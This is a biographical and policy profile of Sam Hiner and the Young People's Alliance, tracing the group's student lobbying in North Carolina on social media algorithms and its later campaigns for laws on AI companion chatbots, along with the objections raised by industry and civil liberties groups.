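# Sam Hiner: from student organizer to executive director of the Young People's Alliance

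## From high school lobbying to running the Young People's Alliance

Sam Hiner is an American political advocate and the executive director of the Young People's Alliance (YPA), a nonprofit that organizes college students to lobby lawmakers. He started it with a childhood friend, Mick Tobin, while both were in high school in North Carolina. He is involved in AI policy debates because YPA campaigns for laws on AI companions, which are chatbots designed or marketed to act as a friend, partner or confidant over time. YPA previously campaigned against the way social media companies choose what minors see. The work of its Human-Like Artificial Intelligence Coalition recently led to bills in several states, according to *Sam Hiner ’25 advocates for young people*, a profile published in January 2026 by UNC-Chapel Hill, where he studied.

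Hiner was 22 at the time of that profile, the most recent dated account of him in the job. He has a degree in economics and sociology. His credibility on AI comes from organizing students and from belonging to the generation that grew up with the products he wants to regulate.

### High school and the founding date

Hiner and Tobin both come from Mooresville, a town about 30 minutes north of Charlotte. In *Mick Tobin, Behind the Badge*, an interview with his college fraternity, Theta Chi, Tobin said their first cause was unrelated to technology. They had seen the state legislature limit an incoming governor's powers and thought it was an unfair way around the voters' choice. They drafted a bill to moderate the practice, met dozens of legislators over Zoom during the pandemic and found one willing to introduce it. The bill died in committee, but Tobin said he loved the process.

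The pandemic helped them because they could lobby a legislator with just a Zoom link, according to *Sam Hiner*, a Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights profile from his student years. The two also ran voter registration drives. Hiner told the group that a young person who went to the legislature alone had little voice in policy, but that an organization with grassroots support and money could advance several issues. Tobin remembers legislators sometimes dismissing them as too young.

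Accounts differ on when the Young People's Alliance began. UNC-Chapel Hill gives May 2020, while InfluenceWatch's *Young People's Alliance*, an entry in the conservative Capital Research Center's directory of advocacy groups, gives 2022. The dates mark different events. In May 2020, two high school students began emailing politicians. On July 1, 2022, their group received its federal tax exemption as a 501(c)(3) charity, which lets donors deduct their gifts and which many foundations require before making a grant. The earlier date comes from the founders themselves, but it fits the rest of their story, since the Zoom meetings took place during the pandemic and Tobin, speaking after the pair had made a Forbes list of young achievers, counted five and a half years of work.

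InfluenceWatch also traces the idea to late 2016, when it says Hiner and Tobin began looking for ways to oppose Republican initiatives in the legislature. It is very doubtful that they were lobbying then, since Hiner, who was 22 in January 2026, was 12 or 13 and had probably not reached high school. More likely, 2016 is the date of the grievance. That December, the Republican majority cut the powers of Roy Cooper, the Democrat who had just won the governorship, weeks before he took office, which matches what Tobin described. The response came more than three years later. Tobin calls the bill they drafted nonpartisan, while InfluenceWatch sees opposition to Republicans. The argument over the group's leanings has continued, for instance in *The Young People's Alliance* (2025), an op-ed from AFA Action, a conservative Christian lobbying organization.

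InfluenceWatch relies on "A Year in Political Advocacy", a post Hiner published on Medium in November 2021, for its account of the earliest campaigns. The post's web address places it in a publication named "NC for Better Government". That may have been an earlier name for the group, which would help explain why InfluenceWatch dates YPA's formation to after Hiner reached college.

### Child marriage and teen driving

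After the bill on governors' powers, YPA took up two more causes, and UNC-Chapel Hill lists both among the group's results. The university wrote that YPA contributed to existing efforts to pass legislation "ending child marriage and protecting teen drivers". North Carolina's laws on both subjects changed in these years, but the changes were less favorable to reformers than the phrase suggests.

Governor Cooper signed the marriage law, Senate Bill 35, on August 26, 2021. Enacted as the North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2021-119* (2021), it raised the minimum age from 14 to 16 by abolishing an exception that let courts allow 14- and 15-year-olds to marry if the couple were expecting a child or already had one. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds can still marry if the other person is no more than four years older. They need either the written consent of one parent with custody, which requires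 no hearing, or an order from a district court. To grant the order, a judge must find that the minor can take on the responsibilities of marriage and that the marriage serves the minor's best interest. If all living parents object, the judge starts from a presumption against the marriage. Pregnancy alone does not justify an order.

Women's rights and child protection groups tried that year to set the minimum marriage age at 18 with no exceptions, then the rule in six states, but failed, according to WFAE's *North Carolina Minimum Marriage Age Now 16 With Bill Signing* (2021), an Associated Press report carried by a Charlotte radio station. State Senator Vickie Sawyer, a Republican, had also lobbied for 18 at first. Her colleagues pushed back, and the coalition settled for 16, according to Cardinal & Pine's *‘Child Marriage Doesn’t Discriminate’*. When Cooper signed the bill, he said it fell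 short of 18.

The change still mattered because neighboring states had raised their own minimum ages, and officials said North Carolina had become a destination for out-of-state couples in which one partner was a minor. About half of the state's 100 counties supplied data to the International Center for Research on Women, and those counties alone had received at least 3,949 marriage license applications involving minors between 2000 and 2019. In 241 of them, the age gap was ten years or more. Statewide estimates reach about 9,000 applications. Iredell Free News, a local outlet, had described the law generously before UNC did, presenting the bill as one that "aims to end child marriage" when the House passed it.

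YPA's part was probably small. Cardinal & Pine credited a years-long campaign by lawmakers of both parties, advocacy organizations and community stakeholders, and quoted a project manager at the Tahirih Justice Center, which runs a program against forced marriage. The Daily Tar Heel (2021), UNC's student newspaper, quoted another sponsor, Senator Danny Britt, thanking "many collaborators on both sides of the aisle". Neither outlet named Hiner or YPA, nor did the Associated Press. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, so the real dispute was over the age, and the reformers lost it. Some involvement by YPA is still plausible, because Sawyer, a lead sponsor of the bill, represented the founders' home county, Iredell, which includes Mooresville.

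What YPA achieved on driving is less clear. InfluenceWatch describes the cause as "extending drivers license probationary periods", and Tobin speaks of improving teen road safety, but neither names a bill. Meanwhile, the legislature was shortening such periods. North Carolina has licensed young drivers in stages since 1997, and originally required learners to hold a permit for 12 months before driving unsupervised. In 2021 lawmakers temporarily cut this to six months for teenagers delayed by the pandemic, in a bill that also began with Senator Sawyer, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. They later extended the six-month period to the end of 2022, when the 12-month rule returned. A few months later, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2023-13* (2023) restored the six-month period until the end of 2023, amended the passenger limits and set the permit period at nine months from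 the start of 2024.

Cooper let the 2023 law take effect without signing it, while warning that it could make the roads less safe, according to ABC11's *Gov. Roy Cooper decries bill shortening permit time for teen drivers*. Shea Denning described the law as a loosening of the rules in the title of her analysis from UNC's School of Government, *General Assembly Loosens Requirements for Teen Licensure*. Some evidence supports Cooper's concern. Jennifer Fernandez, covering a later debate for North Carolina Health News, reported that the crash rate among 16-year-old drivers had risen 13 percent since the state shortened the practice period in 2021. That figure comes from UNC's Highway Safety Research Center, and by itself it cannot separate the effect of the permit rule from other changes after the pandemic. If YPA was campaigning for longer probation, the most it could claim credit for is the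 increase from six months to nine, which still left learners with less practice than they had before 2021.

### From two campuses to a national network

Hiner went to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Tobin to nearby Duke University, and they set up a YPA chapter at each. Both belong to the class of 2025, so if they took the usual four years, they started in August 2021, the month Cooper signed the marriage law. Most of the lobbying for that law therefore happened while they were in high school, although InfluenceWatch dates it to Hiner's time in college.

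According to Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, students on campus wanted to talk about social media. Hiner had seen friends struggle with their body image because of what the platforms showed them. YPA responded with House Bill 644, a 2023 North Carolina bill on algorithms that did not become law. He was already executive director of the group, then called the North Carolina Young People's Alliance. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Promoting democracy critical to Carolina’s mission* gives him that title and reports that he welcomed the university's decision to make promoting democracy a pillar of its strategic plan. By the summer of 2024, with a year of college left, he and Tobin were talking to legislators in the US Capitol about the safety of AI chatbots. After graduating, he based himself in Washington, where he lobbies and runs YPA's strategy.

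Hiner has said that Chapel Hill shaped his idea of who he was speaking for. He told the university that its students come largely from North Carolina and are not "just elites from across the country". He came to think that young people's opinions differ from those of youth activists.

YPA works through campus chapters supported by paid staff. A new chapter starts with conversations about what students at that college care about, Tobin told Theta Chi. The organization then trains its members and gives them briefs, talking points and defined roles. Members register voters, hold town halls, write op-eds and go to lobby days, but Tobin stresses phoning legislators' offices. A caller can ask questions and get to know the staff, and he thinks calls are harder to ignore than posts because offices keep track of calls.

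In practice, the chapters set much of their own agenda. The UC San Diego chapter, which students registered on October 31, 2025, planned a voter registration drive every quarter, visits from legislators, and debate and election watch parties (UC San Diego, 2025). At Howard University in Washington, the founders meant to work only on Howard issues at first. One of them, Safiatou Doukoure, said in The Hilltop's *Howard Opens a Young People’s Alliance Chapter* that she was having trouble finding applicants because students became shy when she mentioned a political organization. They feared being attacked for their beliefs.

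The network has grown quickly, though reported figures differ and none comes from an outside count. InfluenceWatch, citing YPA's website, found nine chapters in October 2023, all in North Carolina. The Hilltop, also citing the website, later reported 26 campuses nationwide. In January 2026, UNC-Chapel Hill reported 65 chapters and 1,800 members, with five full-time employees and more than 70 part-time workers. In the Theta Chi interview, Tobin said that YPA had recruited its 1,800 members across 70 campuses, while the interviewer spoke of 55 campuses in seven states. The figures may differ partly because some include campuses where YPA has recruited someone but has no working chapter.

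By UNC's figures, the average chapter has about 28 members, and there is roughly one part-time worker per chapter. The interviewer also credited YPA with "mobilizing" 20,000 students, more than ten times its membership. Tobin explained that the word covers students who go from caring about an issue to taking civic action that reaches decision makers, such as calling an office or joining a lobby day. One phone call would seem to be enough, so the 20,000 figure is better read as a measure of contact than of lasting support.

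### The AARP for young people

Hiner's long-term goal is for YPA to become "the AARP for young people". AARP, formerly the American Association of Retired Persons, is a membership organization for Americans aged 50 and over. It offers them discounts and insurance and lobbies on Social Security and Medicare. It has about 38 million members, which is largely why politicians listen to it. YPA is far smaller. It also has a harder time keeping members, because a campus chapter loses most of them within four years, while a person can belong to AARP for 30 years or more.

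An organization of this kind needs a platform wider than social media or AI, and Hiner has one. He argues that housing, careers, education and technology are a single issue, "because it's all about access to the American dream", and that his generation lacks "opportunity, affordability and community". Tobin said these three themes came out of YPA's listening sessions with students. Housing costs and career paths fit easily under the first two. Technology seems to fit mainly under the third, on the view that products built to hold attention crowd out time with other people. The themes are broad enough to cover almost anything a student might complain about, which is useful for recruiting but does little to help a staff of five decide what to work on next. Tobin named staying focused while growing quickly as the group's toughest challenge.

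In January 2026, Hiner was preparing the "Declaration for the American Dream", a campaign for the platform. By then, he and Tobin had been named to the Forbes 30 Under 30 list for social impact, though the year is uncertain. Tobin said the listing came after more than five years of work without much recognition, which suggests the 2026 list. But Carolina Alumni Review's *Two Tar Heels Earn Forbes 30 Under 30 Nods* counted only two UNC graduates on that list, neither of them Hiner.

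Hiner wants YPA to last as long as AARP, which dates from 1958. He told UNC that he plans to hand YPA over to somebody young when he gets older.

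## The North Carolina bill on social media algorithms

House Bill 644, YPA's response to students' complaints about social media, would have barred large platforms from using minors' data to choose which posts and advertisements to show them. Hiner was a sophomore when a Republican legislator filed the bill in April 2023, and it stalled eight days later. Its central ban has since reappeared in other North Carolina bills, one of which passed the state Senate in 2026.

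### Hiner's case against personalized feeds

Hiner objected to algorithmic recommendation, in which a platform automatically chooses and ranks what each user sees. He told Chapelboro, a local news site, that young people were getting an "infinite, targeted scroll" designed to keep them on the platform as long as possible. Platforms often build a profile of each user from the posts they engage with, then show them more of the same. Hiner thought this trapped young people in echo chambers that warped their sense of reality. He blamed the algorithms for negative body image, extremism and people's inability to put their phones down. He also objected to targeted advertising because he thought users had no real way to refuse it.

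Ava Smithing, then YPA's advocacy director, explained the mechanism in more detail to a Vermont Senate committee in *Testimony of Ava Smithing, Advocacy Director of the Young People’s Alliance* (2025). Recommendation software counts time spent looking at a post as a sign of interest, even if the user never likes or shares it, so a post that holds a user's attention out of insecurity can be counted as one they like. The software also compares users, a technique called collaborative filtering. If Boston Celtics fans tend to follow the Red Sox, a Celtics fan will start seeing baseball. In Smithing's case, users who lingered on bikini advertisements also tended to watch exercise videos, so she got exercise videos, then diet tips, then posts about skipping meals.

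This explains how a feed can become harmful without anyone at the company intending it, but not how often that happens. Hiner argued mainly from his own experience and that of people around YPA. The bill's findings stated only that unhealthy social media use "has been linked to" depression, eating disorders and other problems. Hiner wanted users to see posts from friends and generally popular posts instead, but a post can become popular by being shocking.

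Hiner told Chapelboro that he had no problem with platforms that brought people together and taught them about the world. In *A Gen Z Perspective* (2024), an essay for a newsletter founded by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, he argued that young people needed regulation to enjoy social media's benefits. He had given up on voluntary reform after dealing with the companies over HB 644. He told Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights that they made little effort to change while spending heavily on lobbying. Their business model gives some support to this view, because platforms earn more when users see and click on more advertisements. If only one company gave up personalization, it would probably lose revenue to its competitors.

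### What the bill required

A House committee revised the North Carolina General Assembly's *Social Media Algorithmic Control in IT Act* (2023) before approving it. The revised bill applied to platforms with more than one million monthly active users in the United States and exempted search engines, email, online shopping, video games and some other services. The bill as filed mentioned a million-user threshold only in its title and defined a minor as anyone "18 or younger", which included some legal adults. The committee changed the definition to under 18.

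The bill required platforms to notify North Carolina users of any age and get their consent before using their personal data in recommendations. Platforms had to ask for consent separately from their terms of service and remain fully functional for anyone who refused. Without the rule on functionality, a company could have made consent a condition of using its platform, and most people would have agreed. Platforms also had to explain their use of data in fewer than 250 words.

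A platform could not use a minor's data to recommend content or select advertisements, even with consent. It could not even base recommendations on the list of accounts a minor followed, although it could show posts from those accounts in chronological order.

Under the bill, a platform could show a 15-year-old in Raleigh posts from the friends and soccer team she followed, newest first. If she searched for soccer cleats, it could show her results and an advertisement for cleats. It could probably also show her popular posts, as long as it did not use her data to pick them. But it could not show her more weight-loss videos based on her pausing on one, suggest other teams based on the one she followed, or move her best friend's posts to the top based on how often she opened them. It also could not choose advertisements using her age, location or browsing history. Algorithms that blocked harmful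 content were exempt. A weight-loss video could still reach her if a friend posted it, because the bill regulated only how platforms selected posts.

All of this depended on her telling the truth about her age. Platforms had to ask users their age but did not have to verify it. If she claimed to be 19, the platform could ask for her consent as if she were an adult, and the bill protected it from liability for relying on her answer. This was a large loophole, but closing it would have meant collecting identity documents or other sensitive data from users, in tension with the bill's aim of protecting privacy.

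A violation would have counted as an unfair or deceptive trade practice from January 2025. The attorney general could have sued, and a private right of action would have let individuals sue if the violation had harmed them. Platforms would have had to certify their compliance to the state every year, and the bill would have set aside $100,000 for a public registry of their privacy policies.

Finally, the bill would have created a 21-member Data Privacy Task Force to report each year on its work, with a focus on social media and mental health. Its members would have included state officials, legislators, a pediatrician and a psychiatrist. One seat was reserved for YPA, and the governor would have filled it on the recommendation of the group's head, Hiner. NC Child was the only other advocacy group the bill named for a seat. YPA's reserved seat is the best documentary evidence that the group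 helped shape the bill, since a legislator working alone would have had little reason to include a small student organization.

### Sixty-two sponsors and no vote

Hiner emailed several lawmakers before Jeff McNeely, a Republican from Hiner's home county, agreed to help. Hiner spent weeks commuting between Chapel Hill and Raleigh to build support, which he said began to "snowball" once McNeely joined. Groups concerned with child safety, education and eating disorders also joined the campaign.

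Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights reported that 62 House members signed on to the bill, more than half of the 120-seat chamber. Plural Policy's legislative tracker also lists 62 sponsors in *Social Media Algorithmic Control in Information Technology Act* (2023), so the figure has a source other than Hiner. Another tracker, LegiScan, classifies the bill as bipartisan in *Votes* (2023).

McNeely filed the bill on April 17. On April 25, the House Judiciary 3 Committee approved a revised version and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to the bill history in the UNC School of Government's *Social Media Algorithmic Control in IT Act* (2023). The bill never left the Appropriations Committee or received a House floor vote, and LegiScan marks it as dead.

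The public record does not show why the bill stalled. It had enough sponsors to pass the House if all of them had voted for it, so a lack of declared supporters was not the problem. More likely, the people who controlled the schedule did not make it a priority. Sponsoring a bill about children's mental health is easy for a legislator and does not commit them to fighting for a vote.

### The objections

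Hiner said that the companies told legislators they were already addressing the harms, and that any regulation would "break the algorithms". The closest public statement to this is a letter that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, sent to the committee on the day it approved the bill. CCIA (2023) warned that many safety mechanisms would be difficult or impossible to operate under HB 644. For example, platforms use automated systems to remove dangerous material and to direct people who search for suicide-related terms to a hotline.

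The bill's text addresses part of this objection. It exempted algorithms that block harmful content, and a hotline shown in response to a search would probably have been legal because the user had asked for something. CCIA's objection was stronger for tools that work without a search. A platform that detected signs of distress in a teenager's behavior and recommended help would have been using a minor's data to recommend content, which the bill prohibited.

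CCIA also argued that the bill would force companies to collect more data about children, including their location, to establish who was covered. The bill required only a self-reported age, but the committee had limited it to North Carolina residents, which gave platforms a reason to find out where users lived. CCIA cited *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down restrictions on indecent material online, as evidence that sorting users by age was unworkable. This comparison is weaker than the argument about data collection, because *Reno* concerned limits on speech and HB 644 would have left every post available.

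The association also wanted to give companies 30 days to correct violations and to allow only the attorney general to sue. It asked to define a minor as someone under 13, in line with the federal children's privacy law. That definition would have excluded the 15-year-old in Raleigh and nearly all the teenagers Hiner had in mind.

Civil liberties groups have raised a different concern about a later bill, House Bill 301 (HB 301), which would ban younger children from social media. Reighlah Collins of the American Civil Liberties Union of North Carolina told legislators that minors have a First Amendment right to access information (Wagner, 2025). This objection mostly does not apply to HB 644, which did not remove anyone from social media. Platforms might still have challenged HB 644 by claiming that the way they rank posts is their own protected speech. Smithing responded to this argument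 when supporting the Vermont bill, saying that limits on data are content-neutral because they do not restrict what a platform may show.

### The bills that followed

The idea returned in several forms. In 2025, Privacy Daily's *NC Kids Privacy Bill Would Cover Biggest Social Platforms* reported that a similar bill had passed the House unanimously the year before and then stalled in the Senate. The article did not name the earlier bill, which remains unidentified. It cannot have been HB 644, which never had a floor vote.

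McNeely tried again in April 2025 with House Bill 860 (HB 860), after Senator Hanig filed a matching Senate bill, SB 514, in March. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Social Media Control in IT Act* (2025) is much stricter than HB 644. By default, minors' accounts would have notifications and autoplay turned off, like counts hidden, and messages from strangers blocked. Courts could award punitive damages. It keeps the task force and YPA's seat on it, but weakens one protection by letting a platform withhold a feature from someone who refuses to share data the feature reasonably needs.

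HB 860 cleared the House commerce committee unanimously on June 17, 2025, according to Carolina Journal. Representative Wyatt Gable, the youngest person ever elected to the legislature, told colleagues that the bill "isn't banning anybody from social media". Hiner had said much the same of HB 644. The committee then sent HB 860 to Appropriations, where HB 644 had died. The UNC School of Government's *Social Media Control in IT Act* (2025) lists no later action. It is unclear what happened to SB 514 after it was filed.

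HB 301 has gone further. It bars children under 14 from having accounts and requires parental consent for those aged 14 and 15. The House passed it 106-6 in May 2025, but the Senate took no action on it until April 2026, according to *NC Senate committee revives stalled social media bill for minors* in Carolina Journal. In June 2026, a Senate committee added a ban on using a child's data to recommend content or choose advertisements, with an exception for blocking harmful material. As summarized in the UNC School of Government's *Social Media & AI Safety*, the new section is closer to HB 644's wording than SB 514 is, which suggests that its drafters consulted the 2023 bill.

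If so, Hiner's proposal is now part of a policy he had not asked for. HB 301 defines a child as someone under 16 and would bar children under 14 from having accounts, so the data ban would mainly protect 14- and 15-year-olds whose parents let them join. HB 644 would have covered 16- and 17-year-olds too.

The Senate passed HB 301 unanimously on June 10, 2026, according to Kingdollar's *NC ban on ‘addictive’ social media for children under 14* (2026). The House then voted 111-0 to reject the Senate's changes, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *House Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #723* (2026). Both chambers appointed negotiators on June 23 and 24 to work out a joint version, the last step listed in the School of Government's history of the bill.

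### The Kids Online Safety Act

YPA also claims to have helped shape the algorithm provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Congress. According to ModernAction's *Kids Online Safety Act*, these provisions would require platforms to tell users when an algorithm relies on their personal data and let them switch to a feed based only on what they provide directly, such as searches and follows. HB 644 was stricter because it made the less personalized feed compulsory for minors.

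The evidence for YPA's claim is weak. A footnote in *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act One Pager July 2024* (2024), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, explains that the provisions came from Senator John Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which a Senate committee added to the larger bill. Thune first introduced his bill in 2019, before Hiner and Tobin began emailing politicians. YPA could have influenced later changes to the wording, but Smithing made a more modest claim to the Vermont senators, saying that YPA had "worked closely" on the act and related privacy bills for two years. More than 250 organizations endorsed the act.

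YPA was more visible as an advocate. On April 17, 2024, Smithing testified before a subcommittee of the US House Energy and Commerce Committee about how Instagram had led her from bikini advertisements to eating disorder content. The committee's *Witness Spotlight* used her story to promote a different bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, which the committee's chair had just announced. When the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91-3 that July, PBS interviewed her for *Bill aimed at protecting children online sparks debate over censorship and privacy*. She has since left YPA. In testimony to Maryland legislators, Smithing (2026) extended her argument to AI chatbots.

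The House never voted on the Senate's bill. In March 2026, YPA and other groups signed a letter, published by Tech Oversight (2026), opposing a House alternative called HR 7757. They complained that it stripped out or disclaimed every provision they had fought for. In June, the House passed a children's online safety package 267-117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out the duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to guard against harm to minors, which senators consider essential.

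## His case against AI companions and the replies to it

Hiner argues that companies make AI companions hard to leave because they earn more when people stay online, which is much the same objection he made to personalized feeds. At first he wanted the law to make chatbot companies act in their users' interests. By late 2025 he was calling for a ban on companions for minors. Trade groups, think tanks and civil liberties advocates reply that such laws would force people to prove their age and take away something many teenagers find useful.

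### From feeds to companions

In January 2025, Hiner told Time magazine that the makers of companion apps designed them to manipulate people into spending more time online. He accused the makers of "love-bombing" new users with intimate messages to get them hooked, as Chow reported in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (2025). That November, in Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025), he called companions a "crutch". He accepted that they could entertain children and relieve loneliness for a while, but thought they weakened children's ability to connect with other people.

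If he is right, the harm reinforces itself because a lonely teenager who feels better after an evening with an AI companion sees friends less, gets less practice at awkward conversations and so has more reason to go back to the companion.

He had similarly told North Carolina legislators that manipulative design kept young people online even when they did not want to be, according to UNC-Chapel Hill. HB 644 could weaken a social media feed by cutting off minors' data, because a feed arranges posts that other people have written, but a companion writes its own material. Replika's chatbots invent family histories and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings, and they could do this even for a user the company knew nothing about. Limits on data would leave these features in place, which may be why Hiner's proposals for AI mostly concern how a chatbot behaves.

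His claim about the companies' motives is harder to prove. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said she hoped to give lonely people a supportive friend, and she may well have meant it. A company that keeps whichever features bring users back could still end up with a manipulative product, so Hiner's case for regulation does not depend on the companies having bad intentions.

### The complaint against Replika

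In January 2025, YPA filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asking it to investigate Luka, the company that makes Replika. The FTC was not required to act on the complaint. YPA filed it with Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had sued another chatbot company, Character.AI.

In part of the complaint, the groups alleged that Luka's advertising misrepresented scientific studies, promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence and used testimonials from people who did not exist. Some testimonials carried real people's social media handles to look genuine, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*. Several advertisements targeted teenagers, although Replika is officially for adults. Hiner said many teens got around the app's safeguards.

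The groups also objected to the app's design. Its chatbots sent blurred "romantic" images, and users who clicked on one saw an offer to buy the premium version. The chatbots also suggested upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. The groups argued that Luka was making users emotionally dependent and then pressing them to spend more time and money.

The advertising claims were easier for the FTC to act on, because an invented testimonial is deceptive whether or not Replika makes anyone lonelier. To act on the design claims, the agency would have had to decide when an emotional appeal becomes unfair pressure, and its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had resisted that kind of judgment. In a 2024 dissent about targeted advertising, he wrote that regulators should avoid creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". Hiner still thought the complaint could make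 progress because both parties in Congress wanted to regulate social media harms.

Replika did not respond to Time's requests for comment. In 2024, Kuyda had answered earlier criticism by saying that nobody could account for everything people say in a chat and that the technology had improved. This partly excuses a chatbot's harmful replies, but it does not explain sales prompts at emotional moments.

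In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to provide information. Luka was not one of them, and nothing public connects the inquiry to YPA's complaint. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), delivered to the US Senate on behalf of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, cites the inquiry.

### From a duty of loyalty to a ban for minors

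When YPA filed the complaint, it also wanted Congress to regulate companions. One idea was a fiduciary relationship between platforms and users, like the one between a lawyer and a client. Later in 2025, Hiner backed a North Carolina bill from Republican Senator Jim Burgin that would have imposed a "duty of loyalty" on chatbot designers, as Pluribus News reported. It would have required companies to prioritize a user's safety in an emergency and take steps to prevent emotional dependence. Hiner hoped the bill would be "a first step".

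By November, YPA wanted to keep minors away from AI companions altogether. It joined a politically mixed group that included the consumer organizations Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, as well as the conservative groups American Compass and Family Policy Alliance. Common Sense Media, Fairplay, All Girls Allowed, the Institute for Families and Technology, and Jonathan Haidt's group The Anxious Generation also took part.

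The group recommended that only adults have access to chatbots that build relationships with users or otherwise behave like humans. Axios reported that a chatbot's features counted as human-like if they might convince someone that it had "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires". Companies would have to use "reasonable" age verification. The FTC, state attorneys general and harmed individuals could enforce such a law. The group was open to exempting therapeutic chatbots if regulators treated them like medical devices or a doctor supervised their use.

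This is probably the Human-Like Artificial Intelligence Coalition that UNC-Chapel Hill credits with prompting bills in several states. The university names neither the members nor the bills, but YPA promotes the Axios article next to its own "Human-Like AI Framework". Public Citizen's *Model State Law* uses very similar language, although nothing shows that YPA helped write it. The model law would prohibit chatbots from simulating feelings or a personal relationship with a minor, and from nudging a minor to come back for companionship.

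Suppose a 15-year-old using a chatbot for algebra mentions that her friends left her out at lunch. Under this model bill, the chatbot could help with the algebra and suggest that she talk to her parents. It could not say that it had felt lonely too, present itself as her friend, or message her the next day offering comfort. If it did, she could sue for $100 to $750 per incident, or her actual damages if higher. The attorney general could seek up to $7,500 for each intentional violation.

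Hiner supports a similar ban in Congress, the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors and create criminal penalties for some sexual content. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). That day, Representatives Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a House version. Hiner praised the House bill's "strong protections" in the announcement (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026).

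YPA has also endorsed a model bill that takes a different approach. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would regulate all chatbots, for users of all ages, without banning companions. A company would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care. Users could sue for $5,000 per violation of the privacy rules. The bill's closest link to HB 644 is its data rules, which would bar companies from using chats to target advertisements or using minors' chats to train their models. More than 70 organizations endorsed the bill, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026), so YPA's endorsement is weak evidence of whether YPA shaped the text.

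A state could adopt both approaches, banning companions for minors and making companies liable for harm to adults. The People-First bill would do more for a lonely 30-year-old, whom an age limit does not protect.

### Hawaii and the weaker state bills

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that in early 2026, legislators in Hawaii, Colorado, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho considered bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law but added exceptions for AI companies. Such bills typically require chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, prevent replies that prompt suicidal thoughts and keep sexual content away from minors. Hiner was tracking Hawaii's version, Senate Bill 3001, and advocating an alternative. In March he warned that such laws would be "cementing the status quo", because legislators would feel they had fixed the problem while minors still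 lacked protection.

All the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service, which could leave out popular chatbots from companies such as Meta and Google. The law would protect a teenager using a dedicated companion app, but might not protect one talking to a similar chatbot inside a social network. There is a reasonable case for exempting a shop's customer service bot because of what it does, regardless of whether it is part of another service.

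The bills also limited lawsuits, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce the law. Businesses have long argued that letting private parties sue encourages frivolous litigation. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the AI advocacy group Transparency Coalition, replied that an attorney general may not have enough staff to enforce the law and often has to ask for money.

The third dispute was over when a company has to treat a user as a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", while Arizona's covered only minors who held an account. The People-First bill also applies when a company should have known from the circumstances. If a user never gave her age but asked for help with eighth-grade homework and complained about her middle school, the People-First bill would probably require the company to treat her as a minor. Under Hawaii's bill, the company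 could argue that it was not reasonably certain of her age, and under Arizona's it would have no extra duties if she had no account.

Google supported the Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona bills. By March 18, the Hawaii bill had passed the Senate and reached a House hearing, where a Google representative suggested changes to the text. Arizona's legislature passed its bill, HB 2311, but the governor vetoed it, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state legislation. Public Citizen had classified the bill as protecting minors only from "extreme harms".

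California offers some evidence on whether a weak law prevents a stronger one. In 2025 the state adopted SB 243, which requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from companions that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit interactions with them. YPA's communications director, Sparkle Rainey, complained in the Washington Examiner's *California fails to protect families from AI exploitation* (2025) that SB 243 lacked AB 1064's protections.

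That fits Hiner's warning, since Newsom could point to the weaker law when he rejected the stronger bill. But the weaker law did not end the debate in California. Newsom committed to building on it the next year, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and in 2026 the Assembly passed another chatbot bill for children, AB 2023.

### Age checks, vague definitions and lost benefits

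Age verification is the hardest problem for Hiner's side, because a company cannot reliably identify minors without checking adults too. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said there was no way to verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy. His group argued that even Hawaii's test could push companies into checking ages or collecting too much data about users' behavior. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a similar case against the GUARD Act, warning of a "surveillance and censorship regime" that could extend age checks to nearly every public chatbot.

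These objections apply more strongly to Hiner's current proposals than they did to HB 644. The 2023 bill let platforms rely on the age a user gave, a loophole the coalition wants to close. Public Citizen's model would let companies collect only the minimum data they need, but adults would still have to verify their age to use a companion. The People-First test avoids checking every user's age, but it gives companies a reason to look for signs of age in private conversations.

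The definitions are a problem too. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, criticizes "nebulous" definitions. The coalition's definition is open to this criticism because behavior that convinces one person that a chatbot has emotions may not convince another. Even "I'm happy to help" could count as a claim to have feelings. A company worried about lawsuits might make its chatbot colder toward teenagers or exclude them.

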